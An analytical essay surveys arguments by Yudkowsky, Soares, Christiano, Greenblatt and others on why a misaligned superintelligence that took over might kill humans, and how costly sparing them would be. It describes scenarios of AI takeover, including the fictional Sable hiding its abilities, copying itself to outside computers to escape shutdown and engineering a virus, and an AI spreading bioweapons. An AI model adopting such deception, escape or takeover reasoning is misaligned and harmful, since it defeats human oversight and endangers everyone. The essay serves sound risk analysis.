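The Sun has far more matter and energy than the Earth. *On Eating the Sun*, a 2025 essay, says it contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and calls it nutritious because it has so much of what computers need. The physicist Seth Lloyd showed that a computer's maximum speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is locked up in its mass. By that measure, the Earth could support about three millionths as much computing speed as the Sun. But the Sun is mostly hydrogen and helium, and lifting a kilogram from its surface takes about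 3,000 times as much energy as lifting one from the Earth. An AI might mine both, but taking the Sun apart would end life on Earth even if the AI left the planet alone.

### What might stop growth earlier

At first, an AI would need people to do the building. *The industrial explosion* describes an initial phase in which AIs make human workers more productive by telling them what to do. This phase would probably come before fully automated robot factories or nanotechnology, and it would involve a great deal of human physical labour. The AI would have a practical reason to keep its workers fed until robots could do the work.

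Heat would have little effect on the machines. A power station with steam at 600°C could in principle turn 67% of its heat into work at today's average surface temperature, about 66% after 12°C of warming, and 57% even if its surroundings were at 100°C. Computers would need more cooling, but many already run at temperatures that would kill a person. An AI that looked after only its machines might therefore keep operating well past the point at which people died.

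A better reason to stop is that industry has far more room to grow in space. Human energy use would have to double 44 times to match the Sun's total output. Industry on Earth could complete only about 14 of those doublings before the surface boiled, so an AI that wanted to keep growing would have to do most of its growing elsewhere.

A hostile AI could also start sending cargo into space early. If it put 1% of the energy people use now into launches, and only a tenth of that went into lifting cargo, it could send about 10 million tonnes a year out of Earth's gravity. That is far more than any existing rocket fleet can lift, but the limit is the number of launchers rather than the energy supply. If factories on the Moon could copy themselves, they would need only a small first shipment.

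The timing of the AI's move into space would make an enormous difference to people. If it stopped adding industry on Earth after seven doublings and grew only in space, its waste heat would warm the planet by about 1.5°C. After nine doublings, the warming would be nearly 6°C, and after eleven it would be more than 20°C. At one doubling a year, the warming would go from 1.5°C to deadly in about four years.

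An AI might stay on Earth for those years because its mines, factories and cooling water were already there. Space industry would depend on supplies from Earth until it could make everything it needed, including computer chips, and each extra factory on Earth might help it reach that point sooner. The AI's move into space wouldn't protect people from losing the Sun later.

Several AIs might find it harder to stop expanding than a single AI would. Redwood Research notes that some AIs might not want rapid expansion, but that it would happen anyway if others did and nobody coordinated or fought to prevent it. Waste heat makes this worse, because an AI that built another reactor would keep all the power while everyone shared the warming. An AI that held back alone would fall behind its rivals, and the Earth would get almost as hot.

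## How the stated motive has changed

Yudkowsky drafted his sentence about atoms in 2006. Since then, he and others who expect AI to kill everyone have also cited farms, land, sunlight, the energy in the biosphere and the danger of rival AIs as motives. Some of these would make killing humans useful to the AI, while others would lead to people's deaths as a side effect.

The motives differ in what the AI would lose if people survived. An AI whose power stations overheated the planet would lose nothing if people found a way to live in the heat. One that wanted bodies as raw material would lose a few dozen kilograms for each survivor. One that killed people because it feared them would fail in its purpose if enough of them survived.

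### Bodies, then farms

In Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, people die because the AI rearranges all the matter in the solar system without considering them. In 2022, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published his *AGI Ruin*, a long list of reasons to expect disaster. He barely argued for a motive there because he assumed that his readers already accepted instrumental convergence. He described how a powerful AI would kill everyone "if it didn't want to not do that", so his argument required only that the AI had no reason to spare them.

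The list includes one motive unrelated to atoms. Developers train AIs partly with reward signals, or scores for good behaviour. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that came to want high scores could get them by deceiving or replacing the people who awarded them. It might therefore kill everyone in a surprise attack and "have control of your reward button forever after". This AI would have no direct use for a forest, though it might still want resources to protect the button.

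Yudkowsky repeated the sentence about atoms almost word for word in 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. According to Bankless' *Full Transcript*, he also compared a superintelligence to a chess program that never makes a move a human could improve on. If people were still alive, he said, the AI would prefer a world in which it had put the atoms of "these people and their farms" to better use. In this version, even a slightly better use would be reason enough to take the atoms, so flesh doesn't have to be good raw material. He didn't say how much the AI would gain.

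The podcast then held a second session for listeners' questions. In Bankless' *Transcript* of it, a host asks why an AI wouldn't simply leave the Earth and ignore people. Yudkowsky replies that it could if it wanted to, but that it would "colonize the universe slightly earlier" if it first consumed the readily accessible energy on the Earth's surface. He agrees that an AI would need to care only a tiny amount to spare people but, like Soares, thinks that making it care a little is hardly easier than making it care completely. Similarly, somebody would still have to write all of Windows 11 for a computer that ran it only occasionally.

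On the podcast, Yudkowsky was already combining a resource motive with a tactical one. The diamondoid bacteria he described would kill everyone in the same second, before the AI had used anybody's atoms. That doesn't fit a resource motive very well, because an AI that only wanted material could just start digging. A secret, simultaneous attack makes sense only against people who might fight back, and Yudkowsky said that a smart AI "doesn't tell you that there's a fight going on".

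### People who could build another AI

The main motive that doesn't involve resources is fear of a rival. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which could threaten the first even if the people themselves couldn't. He thought taking people apart would probably be easier than making all of the first AI's infrastructure safe against whatever they built next. He offered this as an extra reason, since he thought the energy in the biosphere and the Sun was enough to make his case.

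Yudkowsky had made a similar prediction about rivals in *AGI Ruin*, though he was explaining why developers couldn't solve the problem by holding back. He wrote that five other developers would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading one could, and that weaker groups with less computing power would follow. If he is right, the first superintelligence would have little time before somebody built a second.

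The obvious objection is that a powerful AI could watch people instead of killing them. Soares told Clearer Thinking that the data centres behind modern AIs use enough electricity to power a city, and anything that large is hard to hide. Watching could also take little power. Freitas proposed nanomachines to inspect every non-bacterial cell on Earth, and they would use about 10 gigawatts, or 0.05% of the power people use now. Looking for data centres should take much less.

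The AI could also prevent rivals without killing people, by destroying the hardware they would need. Yudkowsky argued that the makers of a safe AI would have to use it to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. His example was burning all GPUs, the chips that most AIs run on, which he called a mild overestimate of what would be needed.

The reply is that killing everyone may still be easier. People left alive would try to make new chips, so the AI would have to watch them for as long as they existed. Better methods might eventually let them build a superintelligence on computers small enough to hide. Killing everyone would have to work only once, and an AI completely indifferent to people would have no reason to accept even a small permanent risk.

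This makes the rival motive more like the biomass argument than it first appears. In both cases, the AI might gain very little by killing people, so a slight reason to spare them could be enough to save them. Soares's comparison also makes killing look better than it should, because he weighed it against the enormous job of protecting all of the AI's infrastructure. Watching people or destroying their chips would take far less effort.

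Fear of rivals is also a better reason to destroy civilisation than to kill everyone. Making advanced chips takes specialised factories and suppliers in many countries. If an AI destroyed those, scattered groups of survivors would be no threat to it for a very long time. The danger from rivals would be greatest soon after a takeover, when several companies might have nearly finished AIs of their own.

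Some people who take the danger seriously prefer to argue that an AI would kill people because they are rivals, not because it wants their atoms. They worry that the claim about atoms makes the whole argument less believable, because almost any other atoms would be easier to collect than those of people, who can run away or defend themselves. One critic thought an AI would most likely kill people because it saw them as a threat. He considered it less likely that the AI would use up what they needed to live, and least likely that it would convert all matter at once. Others answered that an AI would eventually use every atom, so it hardly matters which are easiest to get.

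### Killing to win

A weaker AI might have to fight for power, and killing people could help it win. Holden Karnofsky argued on his blog, Cold Takes, that even AIs no more capable than humans could defeat humanity by quickly growing to rival it in numbers and resources. Unlike a superintelligence, such AIs could easily lose, so they would have more reason to weaken their opponents first, although they would also depend on people to keep the electricity running.

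In Critch and Tsimerman's scenario about AIs that intend to kill, an AI that runs a social media service realises that people might switch it off, and that a disaster might kill them and leave it without electricity. It uses a bribe and a mild threat to get an employee of another company to hand over a more general AI. The two AIs then announce that they control the internet and many of the world's robots. Some people side with them, and a large part of humanity dies in the war that follows.

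The AIs keep the survivors comfortable and entertained to avoid more fighting, while secretly building a robot economy that doesn't need people. Once it is ready, they harvest the biosphere, including the remaining humans, as fuel and building material for a new generation of AIs made of carbon. They kill first to win the war and later to collect resources. The final step closely resembles Freitas's picture of biomass as ore. It is also the least physically convincing part of the story, because coal and methane would supply far more carbon.

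Killing has a different role in the central story of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The story follows Sable, an AI built by the fictional company Galvanic. AI in Context, which made a video version, quotes the opening in detail in its comparison, *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 GPUs for 16 hours to work on maths problems, and Sable does about as much thinking as a person could do in 14,000 years. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, but holds back to avoid attracting attention.

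According to Johnson (2026), in *Book review of 'If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies'*, Sable then secretly copies itself to outside computers and engineers a virus that gives people cancer. To survive, people need gene therapies designed by AI, so they give AIs more computing power even as the disease weakens humanity. AI researchers are the first targets, according to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*.

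This plan suits an AI that isn't yet strong enough to do without people. Killing researchers would remove some of the people most likely to discover Sable or build a rival, while making everyone else ill would give them a reason to keep Sable's computers running. Killing everybody at once would have left nobody to operate the power stations.

The philosopher William MacAskill, whose criticisms Johnson reports, objects that an AI could not care about people at all and still dislike risk. Since a takeover could fail, it might prefer to cooperate with people in return for guaranteed resources. This is a good objection for weaker AIs, which have the most to fear from failure. But Sable expects its developers to shut it down if they find out what it can do, so it would need a reason to trust them before offering to cooperate.

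### Land and heat

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, has one ending in which people survive and another in which they die. In the fatal ending, an AI gradually takes control and builds a robot economy, at first with governments' permission. By 2030, its factories have filled the zones set aside for them, and it starts covering prairies and ice caps with more factories and solar panels. Because people are now in its way, it kills most of them within hours using biological weapons it has secretly spread, and drones hunt down the survivors.

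The AI in this story wants land, which is far more valuable than fuel from human bodies. It has little use for the bodies, although it scans the victims' brains for later study. It still kills people deliberately, while in Critch and Tsimerman's farming scenario, machines also want land but most of the deaths are unplanned.

Sable's story also turns to industrial expansion. In Johnson's summary, the AI develops tiny molecular machines and fusion reactors, and the power plants multiply until the Earth is too hot for people. The oceans boil away as coolant, and the AI eventually turns all of the Earth's matter into factories, solar panels and computers. In The Spectator's shorter account, the cancer kills off humanity, but in Johnson's it mainly helps Sable gain power, and the book's ending does not depend on a coordinated attack.

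Yudkowsky and Soares also use orangutans to explain how people could die without anyone wishing them harm. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) explains that most people would like orangutans to thrive, but people destroy their forests for the land. This comparison is more troubling than the argument from indifference because it suggests that a little goodwill might not be enough. But orangutans, like horses, have survived partly because some people care about them.

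### How much of the resource motive remains

The table compares the main texts. Where a motive changes partway through a story, it gives both stages.

| Text | What the AI wants | How killing comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's chapter (2008) | All the matter in the solar system | People die as it uses the matter |
| *AGI Ruin* (2022) | Control of its surroundings or its reward | A way to get control and keep it |
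| Bankless interviews (2023) | The atoms of people and farms, and an earlier start in space | A surprise attack, before it uses the atoms |
| *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) | Biomass, sunlight and safety from rivals | A side effect of taking energy, or a way to prevent rivals |
| *AI 2027*, fatal ending (2025) | Land for industry | A way to clear the land |
| Critch and Tsimerman, farming scenario (2025) | Land for solar panels | Mostly a side effect |
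| Critch and Tsimerman, scenario with intent (2025) | Power, then biomass and bodies | A way to win, then part of the harvest |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | Power, then energy and all of the Earth's matter | A way to gain power, then a side effect |

Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares withdraws, in any of these texts, the claim that an AI could use human atoms. Johnson quotes a version from their book: "You wouldn't need to hate humanity to use their atoms for something else." In 2022, Yudkowsky expected readers of his list to know the argument already, but a revised introduction to the list on MIRI's website, written after the 2023 Statement on AI Risk, explains that an AI that wanted paperclips would end up with fewer of them if it left people alive.

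Yudkowsky and Soares have also kept the broader claim that an AI would use up the planet. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they write that the most likely result of rushing to build smarter-than-human AI is that it "consumes the Earth for resources in pursuit of some end" and people die in the process.

The idea that living things are especially good fuel has lost emphasis. Soares still relied on it in 2023, but Sable's main source of power is fusion. Another page of the supplement, *Resources for Chapter 5*, makes the general point that humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares are responding to people who hope an AI would keep humans because they are useful, but the point applies equally well to human bodies as a source of energy or carbon.

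The sudden attack with diamondoid bacteria has also become less prominent. It was Yudkowsky's standard example in 2022 and 2023, whereas Sable begins with a virus and builds molecular machines only later. The early part of the story is now easier to defend because it no longer depends on the least certain technology.

Some newer statements hardly depend on what the AI would take from people. MIRI's *The problem* (2025) argues that most states of the world a superintelligence might try to produce "would be incompatible with human life". This claim covers bodies, farms, sunlight and waste heat together. It is much harder to check than a claim about biomass, because nobody can list the possible goals or work out how many would leave people alive.

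The abstract of *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023) distinguishes an AI that kills people to secure resources from one whose operation conflicts with people's need for clean air, water and a stable climate. It adds that wars between superintelligences could make the Earth uninhabitable. Such a war might kill people even if neither side wanted anything from them.

The resource motive has broadened more than it has changed. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument already covered all the matter in the solar system, and Bostrom's 2012 footnote already mentioned both threats and resources. Some of the differences come from the kind of text, since a story needs a plausible order of events and a podcast guest may have only a minute to answer. The old wording is also still in use. When Johnson summarised the book's argument in January 2026, he wrote that an AI might simply find people uninteresting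 and "choose to repurpose their atoms for other goals".

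## What it would cost to spare humans

An AI that cared slightly about people might still kill them if sparing them took too much of its resources. Paul Christiano thinks it would take very little. In his 2023 reply to Soares, he guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. A completely indifferent AI, the kind Soares was writing about, would kill people even for that gain. But an AI willing to use a millionth of its resources on people would be setting aside at least a thousand times what their survival required.

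Christiano therefore thought the argument should be about whether an AI would have any preference about human survival, for or against. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on protecting the environment and respecting gods who probably don't exist, and he expected they would also spend more to help aliens if they met any.

### The price of a month

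Most of what an AI would lose by sparing humans is time. It would have to slow down for a while to stop its industry from making the Earth unlivable, and would then reach distant galaxies later. Christiano guessed that the slowdown would be closer to a month than a year. He thought it would be hours or days under the view, which he associated with MIRI, that an AI would advance much faster.

Cosmologists can estimate what a delay costs. The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so light that left the Earth today could never reach a galaxy now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calls everything within that distance the affectable universe and puts about 20 billion galaxies in it. Light that left a year later would fall about one light year short of the present limit, measured at today's scale. Volume depends on the cube of the radius,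 so the share lost each year is about three times the share of the radius:

3 × 1 / (16.5 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is one part in 5.5 billion. Ord gives one part in 5 billion, a figure that also appears in *The precipice* (Ord 2020). *Astronomical waste*, on the EA Forum, suggests a similar limit from a much cruder argument. The universe has existed for about 10 billion years, so we shouldn't expect it to lose more than about one part in 10 billion of its value each year. According to Ord, slower spacecraft would reach fewer galaxies but lose almost the same proportion of them at any speed above 2% of the speed of light.

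The next table uses Ord's rounded figure. The star counts come from Freethink's *94% of the universe's galaxies are permanently beyond our reach*, which says that about 160 billion stars become unreachable each year.

| Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost | Stars lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 in 44 trillion | 18 million |
| 1 day | 1 in 1.8 trillion | 440 million |
| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 13 billion |
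| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 160 billion |
| 5 years | 1 in 1 billion | 800 billion |

Christiano's range, from a trillionth to a billionth, covers delays of about two days to five years. His month is comfortably inside it.

An AI that left people the entire solar system for ever would give up one star, while one that delayed by a month would lose 13 billion stars. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compared leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault for 77 dollars, but he was measuring the gap against the Sun's output alone. Measured against everything an AI could reach, a month's delay would be like asking Arnault for less than three dollars.

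Getting into space sooner by burning the biosphere looks just as unimportant, though *But why would the AI kill us?* gives it as the reason for haste. If it saved the AI a week, which is a generous estimate, the gain would be one part in 260 billion.

All these figures depend on the universe continuing to expand at an accelerating rate, as most cosmologists expect. They also depend on the AI being patient and on distant galaxies serving its goals as well as nearby ones do. Ord was writing about human civilisation, and he used the slow rate of loss to argue that people have no reason to rush into space. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved their chance of success by one part in 5 billion. A patient AI could make the same calculation, and even a very minor practical reason for keeping people alive might then justify a month's delay.

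### Better reasons to kill

Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%. He thought the most likely reason was conflict between powerful AIs. AIs as a group would gain almost nothing if they all finished their expansion two days sooner, but one that finished two days before its rivals might get a much larger share of everything, so it could be willing to wreck the Earth to win.

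He also thought that a weak AI might kill many people while taking over. It might carry out threats to make people back down, or have no other way to stop them from resisting. He considered this motive negligible too for a very powerful AI, because an advanced civilisation could protect itself from humans using much less than a trillionth of its resources.

His other main worry was an AI with goals that conflict directly with human survival. It might specifically want to turn the Earth into a giant data centre, be too impatient to accept a delay, or simply dislike people. He thought an AI could also kill people for their resources out of pure indifference, but that this was less likely than conflict between AIs, a violent takeover or goals of this kind.

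Soares doubted that AIs would fight long wars over resources, because he expected one of them to gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, the motive Christiano ranked highest becomes less likely. But an AI with that advantage would also give up very little by protecting people, so whether it cared about them would matter even more.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt used similar reasoning in notes for Redwood Research to estimate that if misaligned AIs took over, the chance of human extinction would be about 25%, and about half of the people then alive would die on average. He called the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and the percentages aren't based on any experiment or historical record.

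Greenblatt's definitions affect the result. He doesn't count it as a takeover if the AIs buy their power from people in deals that the AIs mostly keep. He counts an extinction only if the takeover causes it within 300 years. He also counts people as dead if an AI changes them into someone very different without their informed consent, but as alive if they agree to become uploads, which are working copies of their minds on computers.

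He begins with deaths from industrial expansion. He thinks that avoiding them would probably delay the AI by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. He puts the chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive at 85%. That motive could be slight concern for them, or an expectation that somebody else would reward it for sparing them. He then allows a 20% chance that a small motive is not enough:

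0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68

He rounds this to a 70% chance that people are safe from industry. He also sees a 30% chance that the AI would be willing to spend more than a thousandth of its resources on people, which would overcome most obstacles. This lowers the chance of failure from 20% to 15%:

0.85 × 0.85 = 0.72

That leaves a 28% chance that industry kills a large share of people. Some AIs may not want to expand quickly, so he reduces it to 25%, including a 15% chance that everyone dies. The table also lists his figures for the other causes.

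| Cause of death | Chance that a large share die | Chance that everyone dies | Average share killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% | 15% | 30% |
| The AI wants people dead | 8% | 4% | not given |
| The takeover itself | not given | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | not given | about 25% | about 50% |

The figures for the takeover apply only if industry has not already killed everyone. If the causes are independent, the chance of avoiding extinction is:

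0.85 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.78

The chance of extinction is then about 22%, which he rounds up to 25%. In the remaining 75% of cases, he estimates that about 35% of people die. The average is therefore:

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 = 0.51

His 35% also fits the rest of his figures. Those figures imply that, if humanity survives, industry kills about 16% of people on average and the takeover about 21%. Adding a few per cent for AIs that want people dead gives roughly 36%.

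The numbers agree but may still be wrong, and the 85% figure matters most. One reader of the notes put the chance that an AI would have even a small motive to spare people at no more than 10–15%. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, industry would kill a large share of people in about nine out of ten takeovers.

The estimate for the takeover depends partly on the history of coups. Greenblatt found it moderately persuasive that coups usually kill only a small fraction of a country's people and that avoiding bloodshed often helps their leaders. A commenter objected that coup leaders want people to rule over, while an AI might not. Greenblatt answered that an AI could build up power gradually, and that killing people early would make its plans less predictable and provoke a stronger response. The comparison with coups is better evidence about AIs that still depend on human workers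 than about AIs that can run everything with robots.

### When a little care is not enough

An impatient AI would lose much more from delay. Greenblatt says that a small motive to spare humans might fail if a month's delay lost the AI much more than a millionth of what it wanted. An AI that valued things just 1% less for each year it had to wait would lose about one part in 1,200 from a month's delay, some 50 million times what a perfectly patient AI would lose. To spare humans despite that loss, it would need almost the level of concern for them that Greenblatt calls large. He adds that impatient AIs are less likely to attempt a takeover, because they would care less about the distant future and have more reason to accept a deal with people.

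A race between AIs could have the same effect. An AI that paused for a month would fall about 6% behind a rival that kept going if industry doubled every year, and would end up half the rival's size if industry doubled every month. Each AI might therefore refuse to wait even if it preferred that people survive.

An AI might also care slightly about humans but never act on it. Greenblatt observes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, because even a small task takes attention and planning. He thinks this is possible for an AI but unlikely. An AI managing a whole planet's industry could probably assign part of itself to the job, but it would have to do so before the damage became irreversible.

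Finally, an AI could keep people alive without preserving the Earth. Greenblatt imagines it expanding at full speed until it could build shelters, pausing to move everyone inside, and then boiling the oceans. He thinks gathering and sheltering people would probably take less than a month. Leaving the Earth undamaged and doing more of the building in space would probably delay the AI by less than a year, and almost certainly by less than three. Even a three-year delay would reduce the resources it could eventually obtain by only about one part in 1.7 billion, which is consistent with his claim that preserving the Earth would require giving up less than a billionth of them.

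Keeping people only as uploads might use around a trillionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach. By Ord's figure, a delay of less than two days would lose that much, so the AI would have to scan eight billion people very quickly or do it without interrupting its other work. Running the uploads afterwards would take almost none of those resources. Another participant in the discussion argued that storing copies without running them would take even less. Greenblatt agreed that a copy nobody ever runs is effectively a dead person.

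His estimate therefore counts as survival many futures that most people would find terrible, such as one in which people are confined to a shelter on a dead planet. Only some of the AIs that would give up the resources for a shelter would also give up the larger amount needed to keep forests and oceans alive.

### Slight caring and slight spending

One critic thought Greenblatt had misunderstood what it means to care slightly. Someone who values peaches at five dollars and apples at five cents just buys peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI with a slight preference for preserving the Earth might always prefer gaining another galaxy to preserving it.

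Suppose that G is the number of galaxies the AI gets, and S is 1 if people survive and 0 if they don't. The critic has in mind an AI that tries to maximise:

V = G + hS

Here h is the number of galaxies that human survival is worth to it. Ord estimates that about three galaxies become unreachable each year, so a month's delay costs a quarter of a galaxy. The AI will wait only if h is greater than that. Greenblatt has in mind an AI that values its share of what is available:

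V = G/G_max + wS

G_max is the number of galaxies this AI could get without any delay. It will wait a month if w is greater than about one in 60 billion.

The same AI could fit both formulas, because h is w multiplied by G_max. They differ on what happens when an AI discovers how much it can have. If h is fixed, every extra galaxy makes people a smaller part of what the AI cares about, whereas if w is fixed, its concern for people grows with its resources.

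The reader who doubted the 85% imagined an AI that valued each human life at one unit and the use of a star at 1,000, and he expected it to slow its expansion to avoid killing people. Eight billion lives would be worth eight million stars to this AI. By Freethink's figure, that many stars become unreachable in about 26 minutes, so the AI would not delay its expansion by a month to spare everyone.

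Greenblatt replied that by "slight care" he meant a willingness to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He agreed that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter would probably have no reason to favour the people who happened to be using some of it. But he pointed out that humans don't think this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people would not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

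The critic accepted that humans often give small shares of their resources to minor concerns, but thought this was a poor model of AIs trained by reward. He also suggested that if small preferences count, an AI might have others about the Earth, such as making it as beautiful or as law-abiding as possible, and that acting on these could kill people. Greenblatt answered that an AI could satisfy most such preferences and still keep people alive using few resources.

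The critic is right that humans aren't safe just because an AI would need few resources to spare them. The AI also has to care in a way that makes the amount relevant, and Greenblatt's reply describes that kind of care more clearly than it shows why an AI would have it.

### Whether an AI would care

Christiano's main evidence that an AI might give up a small part of its resources to spare humans is how people treat weaker creatures. In an exchange with Soares, he argued that people collectively give far more than a millionth of their resources to protecting such creatures, though nobody designed people to do so. He saw no reason to be confident that AIs would be a million times less kind, particularly since developers train them on human writing and reward them for treating people well.

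He added that a mind with many different preferences has many chances to include a kind one, and that training would put almost no pressure on an AI to lose a preference that took only a trillionth of its resources to satisfy. He conceded that an AI might stop being kind if its training included enough cases in which kindness was a serious disadvantage.

Yudkowsky thinks human kindness depended on a long list of accidents. Early humans traded favours, lived among allies and relatives, and understood others by imagining themselves in their place, whereas AIs will have a different history. Christiano replied that a list of ten separate causes makes kindness look easier to produce, because another kind of mind could become kind through other causes. That is a fair response, but humans are still his only example of kindness arising without anyone aiming for it.

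Soares objected to a different part of the argument. He accepted that people alive today might well have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying their preferences in precisely the right way, but he thought very few forms of concern would turn out like this. An AI might grant wishes that ruined the people who made them, or decide that some improved creature deserved its help more. He also doubted that humans were reliably kind in Christiano's sense. He expected that humans who met a young alien species would try to teach it friendship instead of giving it what it wanted.

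Christiano answered that avoiding murder doesn't require a perfect theory of what people want. When someone objects strongly to being helped in a certain way, he said, a kind person tries something else. Soares came to find it somewhat more plausible that a misaligned AI might keep existing people and alter them to suit itself instead of killing them. By Greenblatt's definition, many of those people would still count as dead.

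Oliver Habryka, who also took part, suspected that an AI might start out with something like human kindness and lose it by thinking further. Concepts such as "existing", "weak" and "preference" might seem confused to a much more intelligent mind, and it might see no reason to favour existing people over better ones it could create. Christiano didn't believe humans would abandon nearly all their kindness to existing creatures if they had longer to reflect.

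Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Not in the way that matters" in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page of their book's online supplement. They warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because it could have many reasons for behaving that way.

This is good advice about interpreting an AI's behaviour, and it weakens Christiano's appeal to training. But it gives no reason to think that an AI is almost certain not to care even slightly about people, and Christiano's argument needs only a moderate chance that it will. Soares makes a similar argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, that developers don't know how to make an AI care. This shows that developers can't count on an AI caring, but it might still acquire some concern for people without anyone planning it.

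### Payment from elsewhere

An AI with no concern for people might still spare them if someone else offered it something in return. It might one day meet an alien civilisation that wanted humans alive and could make such an offer. Some philosophers also take seriously the idea of acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate each do what the other wants because each predicts that the other will reciprocate.

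Christiano suggested that a civilisation that had built a safe AI could simulate other AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated their creators, and reward the ones that behaved kindly. A real AI, unsure whether it was in such a simulation, might spare people in case it was. Sparing them would take so few resources that even a small chance of a reward could be enough reason to do it.

Much of Greenblatt's 85% depends on ideas like these. When a reader asked how much came from trade and how much from kindness, he answered roughly 60% and 40%. He put the chance of sufficient kindness at around 50%. Without trade, by his method, industry would be more likely than not to kill a large share of people.

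Soares replies that somebody would still have to pay. An alien civilisation would have countless other things to spend its resources on, and he asks why it would choose humans over, say, giant gold obelisks. He thinks an AI would more plausibly scan people's brains, kill them, and keep the recordings in case a buyer ever appeared. People might then wake up in an alien zoo billions of years later. Soares would credit the aliens' compassion for that, and he thinks most people would still call what the AI did to them death.

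Acausal trade also requires some civilisations to have kept control of their AIs, because those that lost control would have nothing to offer. Habryka noted that if humanity's only partners were other versions of itself, the argument would partly assume that a safe AI could be built.

*Warning aliens about the dangerous AI we might create* proposes making such a bargain more likely by telling other civilisations about the danger in advance. If they would treat an AI better for having cooperated with its creators, the AI would have a practical reason to look after people. But nobody knows whether anyone would receive the message or care about it.

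### Almost everyone or almost no one

In 2026, John Clark Levin published a much higher estimate than Greenblatt's, with an average of about 89% of people dying if AIs take over. He gave three possible outcomes for superintelligence, whether or not it takes over.

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny number of people kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
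| Fewer than 1% of people die | 63% |

Levin doesn't show how he got from these figures to 89%, but it is easy to reproduce. If the first two outcomes are the takeovers, and half of all people die on average in the second, the result is:

(29 + 0.5 × 8) / (29 + 8) = 0.89

On this reading, almost every takeover kills more than 1% of people, and the 63% consists almost entirely of futures in which AIs never take over. Greenblatt allows for many takeovers in which most people live.

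Levin doubts that an AI would kill billions of people through industry and leave the rest alone. People who saw the oceans about to boil would fight back, and they would either stop the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He also expects human defences to fail suddenly. Hospitals, armies and power grids can keep deaths low during a pandemic or a war, but once they are overwhelmed, deaths can rise very quickly. He compares this with fatal airliner accidents, of which about half kill everyone on board and few kill an intermediate share.

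These are good reasons to expect extreme outcomes, but they don't show that the extreme would usually be death. An aircraft can't choose how hard it hits the ground, while an AI with effectively all power could move people into shelters before it damaged their surroundings. It would also have little reason to kill people for resisting if it could easily prevent them from doing harm. Levin's argument is more convincing for a weaker AI that people could still hurt.

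He also questions whether an AI would weigh what it would lose by sparing people. He says that when current AIs defy humans, they have usually slipped into a confused or malicious persona, and he expects some dangerous future AIs to behave similarly. Such an AI might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so. Neither the small loss from a month's delay nor the prospect of a distant buyer would make much difference to its decision.
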